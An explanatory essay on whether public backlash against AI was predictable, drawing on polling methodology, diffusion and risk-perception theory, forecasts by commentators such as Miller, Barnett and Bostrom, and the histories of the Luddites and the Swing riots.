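# Public hostility toward AI and whether technology backlashes are predictable

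## What a backlash is, and what it would mean to predict one

Public hostility toward a technology means that a large share of a population has negative attitudes toward it or the people who make it. A backlash is hostility that has grown and that people act on, by protesting, refusing to use the technology, voting against it or pressing for restrictions. Familiar examples are the backlashes against textile machinery in early nineteenth-century England, nuclear power in the United States and genetically modified (GM) food in Europe. Since at least 2018, people have predicted that the public would turn against artificial intelligence (AI) as it grew more capable, and by 2026 American pollsters were finding far more people worried about it than excited by it. Whether this is a backlash, and whether anyone could have forecast it from the history of other technologies, depends on how one defines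 a backlash and which technologies one compares.

Political scientists sometimes define backlash more narrowly. Alter and Zürn (2020), in *Conceptualising backlash politics*, require three things: an aim of returning to an earlier social condition, goals and tactics outside ordinary politics, and entry into mainstream debate. The first criterion fits technology badly, because much opposition starts before a technology is in use. People who fight a planned reactor, for example, want to keep things as they are. The third criterion is still worth keeping, because almost every invention draws a few complaints.

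### Attitudes, action and restriction

The word "backlash" covers events at three levels. Attitudes are the opinions people give pollsters. Action includes protest, refusal, votes and sabotage. Restriction is what then happens to the technology, such as a law against it, cancelled projects or slower adoption. Sometimes negative opinion leads to protest and protest leads to law, but the connections can be weak, as they were for onshore wind power in England.

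In 2015 the British government changed the planning rules so that developers could build wind turbines in England only on land that a local or neighbourhood plan already marked as suitable. Ministers never formally banned turbines, according to the British fact-checking charity Full Fact's *What does the Chancellor mean when she talks about ending ‘ban’* (2024). But a proposal also needed "community backing", which the rules did not define. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) reported that the industry took this to mean that one objecting resident could stop a project. Planners approved 17 wind farms in England between 2015 and late 2023, all of them small.

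Polls showed no sign of this. Support for onshore wind stood at 71% in autumn 2016, a record at the time according to CleanTechnica's *UK Public Support For Renewables Stays High* (2016). In spring 2024 it was 77%, with 5% opposed, in the Public Attitudes Tracker of the British energy department, DESNZ (2025). These figures are for the whole United Kingdom, while the rules covered only England. That July a newly elected government ended what its *Policy statement on onshore wind* (UK government, 2024) called a de facto ban, which had lasted nine years. By the following spring support had slipped to 73% and opposition had risen to 8%.

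A small minority can have a lot of influence under rules like these. A neighbour who hates a proposed wind farm has much more reason to attend the planning meeting than someone who likes wind farms in general. A prediction of "a backlash" therefore needs to specify the level, because otherwise almost any week's news would seem to confirm it.

### Reading a poll

Poll results on wind farms also depend heavily on the question. In summer 2025 DESNZ asked people about a wind farm in their own area. Only 35% said they would be happy with one, 14% said they would be unhappy and 34% would not mind either way. This result and the 73% come from different questions, so neither is the "real" figure.

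A poll's reliability depends first on how its sample was chosen. A probability sample is drawn at random from the population, so the pollster can calculate the chance error. Anyone can join an opt-in online panel, and the resulting error can be very large. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random, 3% agreed.

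Roser then compared five probability surveys of American opinion on AI. In all five, more people leaned negative than positive, but the size of the gap varied with the wording, especially with whether the survey offered a middle answer. When Pew offered one, 37% chose it. Two other surveys from early 2026 also differed in this way. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey from February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), asked how AI would affect people personally over the next 20 years. Respondents could answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and 31% expected a negative effect. A month later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle option, and 55% chose harm. The 24-point difference does not show that opinion shifted in a month. The missing middle option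 may explain only part of it, because the questions also differ in wording and time horizon.

The safest comparison is between answers to the same question at different times, though even then one has to check for small changes in how the question was asked. Pew's figures for Americans who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, but Pew reworded the question for the 2026 survey.

Salience is the weight people give an issue compared with others, for instance when they vote. It is harder to measure, because people who are asked about AI will give an opinion even if they had not thought about it that month. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 80 percent of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, but nearly all of them could still base their vote on another issue, such as grocery prices. Better evidence comes from asking people to name the most important problem without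 prompting them, or from observing what they give up time or money for.

### Use and approval

Adoption has its own theory, which the American sociologist Everett Rogers made famous. *Complex Adaptive Systems and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, Medina and colleagues, 2005) defines diffusion as the process by which an innovation spreads through communication channels, over time, among the members of a social system. The first important studies tracked the spread of hybrid seed corn among Iowa farmers. Plotted against time, the total number of adopters usually forms an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off once everyone who was going to adopt has done so.

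The arithmetic behind the S, as *Faster Is More Different* sets it out, starts from an assumption that adoption times follow a bell curve. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t is Φ((t − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Rogers cut the bell curve into five groups:

| Group | Time of adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | more than 2σ before the mean | 2.5% |
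| Early adopters | between 2σ and 1σ before | 13.5% |
| Early majority | from 1σ before up to the mean | 34% |
| Late majority | from the mean to 1σ after | 34% |
| Laggards | more than 1σ after | 16% |

Rogers set the sizes of these groups by definition, so they aren't findings about human nature. The more substantial idea is critical mass, the point at which enough people have adopted an innovation for its spread to sustain itself. Rogers and his colleagues also say that people adopt an innovation faster when they see it as better than what it replaces, compatible with their values, easy to grasp, visible in use and possible to try a little at a time.

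The curve counts adopters without measuring their approval, so somebody who takes up a technology with enthusiasm adds the same one to the count as somebody whose employer insisted. Rogers also wrote little about people who stop using a technology, giving the reversal of adoption about 5 of his book's 550 pages, according to *The Law of Attrition*, a paper on people who stop using online health programmes. A backlash might flatten the curve early, but so would a dull product or a better rival, which makes slow adoption weak evidence of hostility.

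Use and approval can even move in opposite directions. Between April 2025 and March 2026 the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac University that they had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Over the same months the share expecting more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55%. (The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% and the share expecting more good only from 38% to 34%, so much of the souring may have come from people making up their minds for the first time.)

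People may use something they disapprove of because they don't want to be left out while others use it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their social media account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But when the researchers asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the university, including the respondent's own, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay to have it happen.

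The two answers are consistent. Suppose a person gets u(1,X) from using a product when a share X of others use it, and u(0,X) from staying out. The price is p, and her utility is zero in a world where nobody uses the product. She will use it whenever u(1,X) − p is greater than u(0,X), and wish it did not exist whenever u(1,X) − p is below zero. Both hold if using the product leaves her worse off than a world without it, but being the one left out is worse still. The most common reason students gave for remaining was fear of missing out. When the researchers repeated the design with map apps, where a non-user loses little from other people's use, the average user did not want the product gone.

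Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to join the deactivation study, and people willing to switch off an app for money may like it less than others do. Still, the result shows that heavy use of a technology does not prove that the public is at ease with it, or that users who complain about it don't mean what they say.

### Three claims and how to test them

People who call a backlash predictable may be making any of three claims. The recurrence claim is that most major technologies face one. The timing claim is that it comes at a recognisable point, such as when capability or visible harm rises. The passing claim is that it fades as people become familiar with the technology. A person can hold any of these claims without the others. For example, someone may be right that most major technologies face a backlash but not know whether to expect one next year or in thirty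 years.

The psychologist Amy Orben has published something close to all three. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a loop in which worry spreads as more people take up a new technology, politicians hand the problem to scientists, and the scientists work too slowly to settle it before the worry moves to a newer technology. Radio is the main example. Americans owned 6,000 radio sets in 1922 and 44 million in 1940, and in 1941 a paediatrician reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Hardly anyone worries about radio drama now. But most of what Orben describes is anxious attitudes about children's leisure. Comic books are an exception, since alarm over them helped bring in restrictive legislation.

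To test whether backlashes recur, a researcher would list major technologies without looking at how the public received them, decide in advance how much protest or refusal counts as a backlash, and check whether more than half of the list qualifies. A result well below half would refute the claim. The threshold matters as much as the list, because if a single campaign group were enough, every technology would qualify and the claim would be useless.

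A claim about when backlashes happen needs a marker that can be dated without reference to the hostility, such as the share of people using the technology, a major accident, or capability, meaning what the systems can do in tests and real work. (Public beliefs about capability are a separate matter, and may lag behind it or run ahead.) The claim would gain support if backlashes in different cases began soon after the same marker, and if the marker seldom occurred without a backlash. It would lose support if backlashes were scattered across decades, or if a technology at the same level of capability met strong hostility in one country and indifference in another. The marker should be chosen in advance. Capability, use and harm tend to rise together, so in a single case almost any of them can look like the trigger.

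The claim that hostility passes is the easiest to confirm by mistake. Hostility can fade because people get used to a technology, but also because regulators make it safer, its makers withdraw it, or its opponents die of old age. Orben's explanation is that attention moves on, rather than that people become familiar with the technology, so it gives no reason to expect calm while a technology stays in the news. The claim would be well supported if the same people grew less hostile as they gained experience with a technology that had changed little. Hostility that lasted through decades of exposure would count against it. Comparing users with non-users at one point in time is weak evidence, because people who like a technology are more likely to start using it.

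### The cases that nobody remembers

Orben's cycle includes only panics that happened, which is natural in a study of panics but cannot yield a rate. Suppose that people feared ten major technologies, that three of them met a backlash, and that a generation later everyone remembers only those three. Someone reasoning from memory would find three backlashes in three cases, or 100%, when the true rate is 30%. If there were also ten major technologies that nobody feared and that met no backlash, the rate for all major technologies, which is what the recurrence claim is about, would be 3 in 20, or 15%.

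The same mistake distorts reasoning about causes, and can make accidents seem more likely to lead to a backlash than they are. If all three remembered backlashes followed a conspicuous accident, but four of the seven forgotten technologies had accidents too, then only three of the seven technologies that had accidents faced a backlash. A forecaster who predicted a backlash after each accident would have been wrong more often than right.

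Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) shows how this can mislead. Scholars had noticed that the governments of fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all kept labour unions weak, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries for labour repression, from 1 to 4, and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. The relationship disappeared. Repression accounted for 7% of the variation in growth, the slope was slightly negative, and slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often. She cautioned that so simple a test could not prove the original idea false, only that the chosen cases had never supported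 it.

Cases picked by outcome are well suited to testing necessary conditions, a use that *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* defends. If someone claims that no backlash occurs without a disaster, a single backlash without one refutes the claim, and machine breaking, nuclear power and GM food can serve as test cases. To learn how often backlashes occur or what sets them off, one also needs technologies like nanotechnology and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), where people expected a revolt that either did not arrive or did not last. Even then, a handful of cases that historians happened to find interesting is not a random sample, and it can refute a general claim much more easily than it can establish one.

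## Why people predicted a backlash against AI, and why others expected it to pass

Most people who forecast a backlash against AI reasoned from an earlier backlash they remembered, and in Britain that was usually the one against GM food. In September 2018 the physicist Jim Al-Khalili, newly elected president of the British Science Association, told reporters there was "a real danger of a public backlash against AI", perhaps like the one against GM food. Laursen (2018) reported in *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash* that Al-Khalili worried regulation might come too late, in which case public services would fail to make full use of AI and inequality could grow.

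Al-Khalili repeated the warning in March 2019 in *We're a global leader in AI*, a post on the British government's Industrial Strategy blog. This time he said that if nobody controlled AI, people might lose privacy, equality, jobs and any clear view of how the systems work. The danger was real, he said, if scientists, companies and politicians failed to consult the public and regulate in time. The condition makes his forecast hard to judge, because if hostility had never come, he could have credited the consultation.

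Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, also compared AI with GM crops when she spoke to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 5 July 2023 (*The work of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser*, 2023). She hoped that an international AI summit planned for that autumn would discuss "public acceptability". When an MP asked what she meant, she replied, "Do you remember what happened with GM crops?" and said she did not want a repeat. Earlier in the session she had called herself an AI optimist. She and Al-Khalili both wanted the public to have the technology and feared that people would refuse it.

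Two of the MPs then gave different reasons why people refuse AI. Dawn Butler thought people would accept it once the law made them feel safe, and called the government's plans too light. Stephen Metcalfe, who wanted the public to have an active role, said that people do not trust what they do not understand. Butler's view implies that hostility should fall when rules get stricter, and Metcalfe's that it should fall as people learn more, whatever the rules are, but the GM comparison does not show which of them is right.

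*The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), published by the American think tank Brookings, made a similar forecast without using GM food as a precedent. It describes a "common reform cycle", with cars, television and the internet as examples, in which advocates promise wide benefits, problems accumulate, the public demands action and politicians regulate. It also draws on *Techlash* (2023), in which Tom Wheeler predicted that rapid innovation combined with concentrated wealth would bring demands for oversight, as it had in the early twentieth century.

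This is the recurrence claim, with restriction as the last stage. Its three examples are all technologies that the public eventually wanted regulated, so they cannot show how often the public comes to want regulation. They also suggest a mild backlash. Americans demanded speed limits and seat belts while buying more cars, which is much milder than keeping a product off the market. Brookings and McLean could both predict a "backlash" and expect very different futures for AI.

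### Miller's chain from fear to shortage

In May 2023, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a much more detailed forecast in an essay for a prize competition. The competition asked how likely it was that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by January 2043. AGI means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Miller thought most forecasters concentrated on technical difficulty and assumed that money and talent would keep flowing. He expected a public backlash to cut off both.

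His argument starts with a fear that people already have. From *Frankenstein* (1818) to *The Terminator*, fiction has taught the public to expect trouble from artificial minds, so a trigger only has to connect the old fear to the news. He described three main triggers:

- Unemployment, which he expected to provoke a backlash within 5 to 20 years. The newly jobless would include lawyers, teachers and programmers, who are educated, politically engaged and, once out of work, free to organise.
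- Sex, including deepfake pornography and AI companions that the public might come to see as slaves.
- Violence, such as hacked cars and assassination drones. Companies would disown each incident, but people might notice that AI was involved every time.

Miller argued that enough of this would turn dislike into moral stigma. People would see AI as evil, and its researchers and anyone who dealt with them as tainted. Researchers, who are used to admiration and can easily find other work, would leave for fields like cybersecurity. Investors who screen companies on ethical grounds would sell their shares, and the share price of a large corporation that owned a disgraced AI lab would fall. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing and office space would turn AI firms away. Governments could then easily pass laws against AI, as they did against chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning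 in the 1990s.

Miller argued for some of these links and assumed others. He made a real case that jobless professionals would be formidable opponents. He also gave examples of law following stigma in both directions, noting that American states legalised cannabis as the stigma around it faded. But he gave little reason to expect the middle step, disgust at AI researchers as a class. Someone who loses a job to AI may blame the employer, and the victim of a deepfake may blame the man who made it. Popular films about murderous computers are also weak evidence of latent fear, since their audiences kept buying computers.

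Miller called a backlash strong enough to slow AGI by 2043 fairly likely but gave no number. For an outcome that depends on several steps to be likely, each step must be very likely. Suppose four things must happen: a trigger, a turn to moral stigma, a real loss of some resource, and a delay long enough to matter. If each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Miller's prediction is helped by the fact that losing any one of the resources might be enough.

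Readers who replied online disputed both the first and last steps of Miller's argument. One pointed out that the sex trigger, applied to the past, would have predicted bans on the internet and video games. The same reader thought Miller had left out profit, since a small improvement in how well AI understands text is useful to many businesses, whereas human cloning promised uncertain gains and needed specialised technology. Miller answered that the benefits of AGI were speculative, and that a public that had turned against AI would not believe in them anyway.

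Another reader asked which technologies stigma had ever slowed. Nuclear power and some kinds of genetic engineering seemed plausible, but few people shun nuclear scientists, and both fields need controlled materials or special laboratories. AI research is easier to do in private. Miller's examples were behaviour genetics, intelligence research and evolutionary psychology, which he believes political stigma has badly held back. Those fields depend on grants and on students choosing them, so it is much easier to deprive them of money and people than a company with paying customers. The same reader expected plenty of outrage but little delay, because misuse of existing systems would probably cause the outrage, and the response would be poorly targeted at the development of more powerful ones.

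When someone asked whether he was predicting or recommending a backlash, Miller said he was predicting one, but would probably go on to argue for it as a way to reduce the risk of human extinction. He also said it was an open question whether instincts for ostracising wrongdoers could work across billions of people.

By late 2026 some stigma had appeared, though mostly not against researchers. In the arts, it fell on people who used AI. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, cite a survey in which 99% of visual artists disliked AI and 85% refused to use it at all, and report that writers have lost book deals on suspicion of using it. The same paper describes an unprecedented worldwide expansion of data centres, so investors and suppliers have not withdrawn.

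### Would fear grow with capability, and could it go too far?

Miller's prediction depended on a scandal or a wave of layoffs, but Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, thought that visible progress in AI might be enough. He was arguing against a belief he found common among people who worry about AI, that society would ignore the danger until it was too late. He expected governments to regulate as companies rolled out more powerful systems. He thought the rules would get stricter and popular fear of losing control would grow as AI became more capable.

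Barnett's evidence came from 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI, Britain called an international summit, and leading scientists signed a statement warning of extinction. AI was still fairly harmless then and its economic effects were tiny, so he credited the striking progress of language models more than any campaign. One reader objected that these policies had not happened by themselves.

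Barnett also discussed a scenario by Marius Hobbhahn in which an AI-designed virus kills about 1,000 people and the public forgets it as quickly as it would an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had replied that people understand oil spills and don't see one as a sign that many more will follow. He argued that harm from a poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year would alarm them far more.

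By May 2025, AI had become more capable since Barnett made his forecast, but federal restrictions had loosened. According to Brookings, President Trump had repealed the executive order, and Congress was considering a ten-year block on state AI laws. This happened even though 72% of American adults said in a 2025 survey that they had concerns about AI. Barnett's forecast allowed much more time, however. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting deception by the most powerful models before 2035. He worried more about whether the rules would be good than whether they would come, and cited the 1998 American copyright law, which made it illegal to bypass digital locks even when nobody copied anything unlawfully.

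The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had spent years warning that advanced AI might end humanity, told UnHerd in 2023 that he had started to worry about people fearing AI too much. He said that people move in herds and that criticism of AI might become a stampede. AI could become so stigmatised that nobody dared say anything good about it, and a ban could become permanent. He thought this unlikely, though more likely than a year earlier, and he still wanted slightly more concern about AI than there was at the time.

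Bostrom thought a permanent ban on AI would be very bad partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. He expected separate threats from synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI, and thought that a superintelligent AI, if people survived building it, could deal with the other two. The order in which the technologies arrive would therefore affect the chance of survival. To use invented figures, if the risk of destroying humanity were 5% for biology, 5% for nanotechnology and 10% for AI, the chance of surviving all three with AI last would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81%. With AI first, it would be 90%, because people would only have to survive the risk from AI.

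The comparison assumes that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Bostrom acknowledged that people need time to prepare, but on these figures waiting would be justified only if it cut the risk from AI to about 0.3%, down from 10%. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 50% and the other risks near zero, even a modest gain in safety would justify waiting.

*Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected the replies. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, agreed that never building it would be a catastrophe but thought underreaction was far more likely and far more harmful. Rob Miles expected both errors together, with governments taking dramatic steps that help little and neglecting simple ones that would help a lot. Much of this disagreement is about how hard AI is to stop. A panic is dangerous if a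 few laws could halt development permanently, but if thousands of firms and several governments will continue regardless, even intense fear may only slow them.

### Dread and the unknown

The American psychologist Paul Slovic offered the best-known explanation for why people can fear a technology out of proportion to the deaths it causes. His paper *Perception of risk* (1987) summarised a decade of research. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether the harm is delayed and whether one accident could kill many people. The ratings clustered along two dimensions.

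Dread risk covers hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on them, with the dangers and benefits unfairly shared. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Bicycles score low on both and nuclear power scores high on both. The higher a hazard's dread score, the more strictly people want governments to regulate it. Expected deaths are a much weaker predictor of how much regulation people want. When psychologists repeated the original 1978 survey with Americans almost four decades later, the ranking of risks had hardly changed and dread mattered even more.

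AI seems likely to score high on both. Few people feel they chose it, and some of its own developers say it could escape human control. McLean told the MPs that the newest models' capabilities had surprised their developers. Slovic's work also supports Schubert's point about oil spills. A train crash can kill many people without causing much alarm beyond the victims' families, because people understand trains, but a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause an uproar if people take it as a warning of worse accidents.

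The theory explains timing less well because it compares hazards with one another. It can explain why people fear reactors more than bicycles, but not why hostility rises in a particular year. It is more relevant to the claim that hostility toward AI would pass, since experience makes a hazard less unknown but not necessarily less dreadful. Hardly anyone has grown comfortable with nuclear weapons, which have existed since 1945. Similarly, years of using chatbots might calm fears about chatbots but not the fear of losing control of AI.

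### Why a panic might pass

Several theories predict, for different reasons, that public alarm rises and then falls. The British sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in 1972 with a study of the mods and rockers, rival groups of young people whose fights in seaside towns filled the newspapers. In his account, the press exaggerates a fairly minor incident. Politicians and other public figures then condemn the people involved as a threat to society's values, experts offer diagnoses, and the authorities respond with policing or new laws. The alarm is greater than the harm justifies, and it is usually directed at a group with little power, whose members Cohen called folk devils.

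The moral panics Cohen described subside, but the laws and police powers they bring can remain for decades. Even if a panic about AI faded, the laws it produced could therefore still hold the technology back. There is also some reason to doubt that panics fade as they used to. *Social media and moral panics* groups the alarm about social media with earlier ones over penny dreadfuls, pinball, comic books and violent videos, but argues that platforms now also spread alarm and give people somewhere to fight about it.

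The American economist Anthony Downs offered a less dramatic explanation in *Up and Down with Ecology*, also from 1972. His issue-attention cycle describes how public attention to a problem rises and falls. A problem exists for years while only specialists care about it. Then some event alarms the public, which is confident at first that the problem can be solved. Enthusiasm cools as people realise what they would have to give up to solve it, and interest settles at a low level, with occasional revivals. People can stop thinking about a technology while still disliking it. The agencies and programmes that governments set up at the peak usually survive, as they do after Cohen's panics.

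Downs did not think every issue followed this path. Issues that follow it tend to hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and stop being exciting. AI fits the second condition well. It fits the first only as long as the layoffs stay concentrated in a few occupations, and the third looks doubtful while companies keep releasing more capable models. The sacrifice a solution requires may matter more, since many of the people who want AI restrained would have to give up tools they use every week.

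Orben's idea of a cycle, in which worry about children moves from one technology to the next before scientists can settle it, came from her research on digital technology and teenagers' mental health. According to a profile in Future, the link she found was about as large as the link between mental health and eating potatoes. She wanted to know why so many people believed it was larger. Part of her answer is that people attach changes in young people's behaviour to whatever large, abstract worry is already circulating. She also thinks researchers lack a shared theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with each new one. What they learned about radio, for example, was little help with television.

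The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, liked this idea. Its 2020 podcast *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* is about "predictable cycles of technology panic", and the introduction includes a complaint about generations of fear mongers. Orben, however, objects that the cycle delays the policies needed to make technology benefit society, so she sees slow government action as part of the problem.

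The Center for Data Innovation, ITIF's research centre on data policy, expected fears about AI to pass. Its *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and Regulatory Caution* (2023) describes a four-stage "Tech Panic Cycle" in which fears rise, peak and then decline as the public gets to know a technology and its benefits. The Center cited the printing press, the phonograph and the Cinématographe (an early film camera and projector) as precedents. It judged that the panic over generative AI was entering its most volatile stage and advised politicians to put regulation aimed at the technology on hold.

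The three precedents do not support the advice very well. English governments licensed printing, with interruptions, until 1695, and Chicago's police began to censor films in 1907, although the Center thought that politicians of the time were unlikely to do much to restrict such inventions. The list includes only media and leaves out nuclear power and GM food, the cases that worry people who expect a lasting backlash. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Tech panic cycle* (2024) reprints the Center's example for the final stage, "Moving On", in which *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in 2000 and a more measured sequel eight years later, but two magazine articles are weak evidence about the public.

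The Center also gave no date for the peak. In 2026, three years after its report, American polls still showed far more worry about AI than excitement. A believer in the cycle can reply that the peak is yet to come, but that reply is available in any year. Because the theory sets no deadline, it can't help a politician decide how long to wait.

*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, a 2026 paper, suggests more cautiously that some current concerns about AI may fade, as worries about privacy did after portable cameras arrived. Those worries may have faded partly because of a new law, and not only because people got used to cameras. In 1902 New York's highest court refused to stop a flour company from using a young woman's portrait in its advertising without her consent. After an outcry, the state legislature banned the practice the following year.

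The most direct evidence that experience matters comes from *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, which found that people who have personal experience with a new technology are less inclined to believe that it corrupts the young. Few people now complain that books ruin children, as some did when printing was new. But if comfort depends on having grown up with a technology, hostility may fade mainly as one generation replaces another. That could take decades, which is too long to help a company that has a factory to build this year.

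### Resistance as a signal

The social psychologist Martin Bauer, who edited *Resistance to New Technology* (1995), compared resistance to a technology with pain in a body. Pain draws attention to the place that hurts, makes a person stop and find out what is wrong, and leads to a change in behaviour. Bauer argued that resistance can likewise show developers and regulators what is wrong with an innovation's design or the way they are introducing it. The theories described earlier all treat hostility as something that happens to a technology from outside.

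On this view, hostility follows no standard curve because its course depends on how the makers respond. People should calm down if the makers fix the fault, but the trouble should continue if they dismiss the complaints as ignorance. The residents who protested over pollution from the gas turbines at Colossus 1, a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI, were complaining about something the company could change. Fear that AI will one day escape control is harder to address this way, because nobody can identify a specific part to replace.

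Protest, like pain, can mislead, since people may object to a harmless product and ignore a dangerous one. Bauer's comparison of the two is most useful as a check on the word "panic", which assumes that the alarm exceeds the harm. Showing that requires a separate measure of the harm, which the cycle theories seldom include. A worry can also fade even if it was justified.

### Are AI companies feeding the fear?

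Luccioni and LaCroix accept that there is a moral panic about AI but think it reverses the usual pattern. In Cohen's cases, people in authority attack a group with little power. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the loudest alarm about AI comes from the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading companies, and is about an imaginary all-powerful machine. They think this alarm benefits these companies. Warning that a product could destroy civilisation also advertises how powerful it is, and distracts from pollution, surveillance and the use of other people's work without permission. It can also justify costly licensing rules that large firms can afford and small rivals cannot. Angry protesters who talk about "AI" as one menacing thing may therefore be helping the companies they oppose.

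If this were the main source of public hostility, people should mostly fear what the companies warn about. In the 2025 survey that Brookings cited, Americans worried about privacy, cybersecurity, lack of transparency, and racial and gender bias. Those are complaints about existing systems, and Al-Khalili was naming several of them in 2019, well before chief executives' warnings of extinction became front-page news. The placards at recent protests, as Luccioni and LaCroix describe them, mix killer robots with surveillance cameras and figures on how much water chatbots use. (A survey that reads out a list of worries will partly get its own list back, so the Brookings evidence is suggestive at best.)

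People outside the companies also raise the alarm about AI, and not all the companies do. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves mention open letters that thousands of researchers and policymakers signed, and Bostrom was warning about superintelligent machines before OpenAI existed. In June 2023 the technology investor Marc Andreessen published an essay that dismissed fears of AI as a moral panic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for regulation in 2023 but told it in 2025 that none was needed. Luccioni and LaCroix's argument is conceptual, and they offer no survey or experiment to show that hearing a company's warning makes anyone more hostile. They explain opposition to data centres by pointing to strained power grids and water supplies, material grievances that fit Bauer's picture better than Cohen's.

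They are more convincing about the word "AI", which covers chatbots, cancer detectors, face recognition and machines that do not exist yet. People switch between these meanings without noticing. Miller's forecast depended on people hearing about a layoff, a deepfake and a drone attack and blaming one thing for all three. As long as companies, newspapers and protesters call that thing AI, anger at one product can spread to others that have little in common with it.

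## Machine breaking in England, 1811–1832

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. They were selective about what they attacked, though people now call anyone who dislikes technology a Luddite. In a single raid they might smash one kind of machine and leave another kind in the same room untouched.

*'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) follows the Luddites through three regions. The attacks began in Nottinghamshire, where villagers knitted stockings on frames that most of them rented. Merchants called hosiers paid them by the piece. The knitters attacked "wide frames" after hosiers began using them to make flat cloth that could be cut up and sewn into cheap stockings. The frames were not new, and nobody had objected when workshops used them for other goods. Making stockings this way took less skill, so women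 and apprentices could do it, and the knitters thought the shoddy stockings would ruin the trade.

The knitters wanted the old piece rates and an end to cheap stockings. They thought the law was on their side because a charter from Charles II allowed the destruction of frames that made fraudulent goods. At first, some only removed the jack-wire, which stopped a frame without ruining it. When the hosiers would not compromise, a crowd broke fifty frames in the village of Arnold in March 1811. That November, raiders at a house in Bulwell smashed all the wide frames and spared the standard ones, though they also destroyed the furniture in revenge for being shot at. By February 1812, the knitters had broken about a thousand machines, according to The Victorian Web.

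They also negotiated with the hosiers, who recommended the old prices in March 1811. That agreement seems to have held through the summer. Attacks fell off again after talks in early December, then resumed when many hosiers ignored the terms the others had accepted. This fits Bauer's comparison of resistance to pain, since the attacks eased when employers dealt with the complaint.

In Yorkshire, croppers trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, and they fought a new machine, the shearing frame, that would make them unnecessary. James Brook, a workshop owner in Honley, had already dismantled his frame out of fear, but raiders smashed it anyway and left his other shears alone. By early April 1812 most small workshops had taken down their frames or lost them, but the large mills still had theirs. When a crowd attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds with hammers and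 axes, Cartwright and a guard of soldiers fired on them and fatally wounded two men. Later that month gunmen murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.

In Lancashire and Cheshire, machine breakers attacked steam-powered looms amid food riots and radical politics. On 24 April, rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 looms.

### Troops, the gallows and a failed petition

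Frame-breaking was already punishable by up to 14 years' transportation to a penal colony when Parliament made it a capital crime in March 1812. Nottingham's town clerk, who opposed the Luddites, had warned that this would backfire because his informers refused to give evidence that might get someone executed. Randall judges that the law was useless for securing convictions but did frighten people.

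The army probably mattered more. By early May the government had more soldiers facing the Luddites than Wellington had taken to fight the French in Spain and Portugal. Including the local militia, the force numbered perhaps 35,000. Commanders used spies, night patrols and mass arrests, and some magistrates probably tortured suspects. In January 1813 a special court in York sent 17 men to the gallows, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*.

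The Nottinghamshire knitters also asked Parliament to regulate their trade. They collected more than 10,000 signatures in a few days in support of a bill, but the House of Lords rejected it in July 1812.

### The Swing riots

Farm labourers carried out the next large wave of machine breaking. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do the work of five. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy the machines, and the unrest spread across 45 counties. Farmers received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". The rioters also demanded higher wages and more generous poor relief, and many set fire to farm buildings and haystacks.

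Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, 44 years before the riots of 1830, and farmers had been adopting it faster since about 1810. A prediction based on the date of invention would have been wrong by a generation. The spread of the machines also does not explain why the riots began in 1830 in particular. That year also brought bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium.

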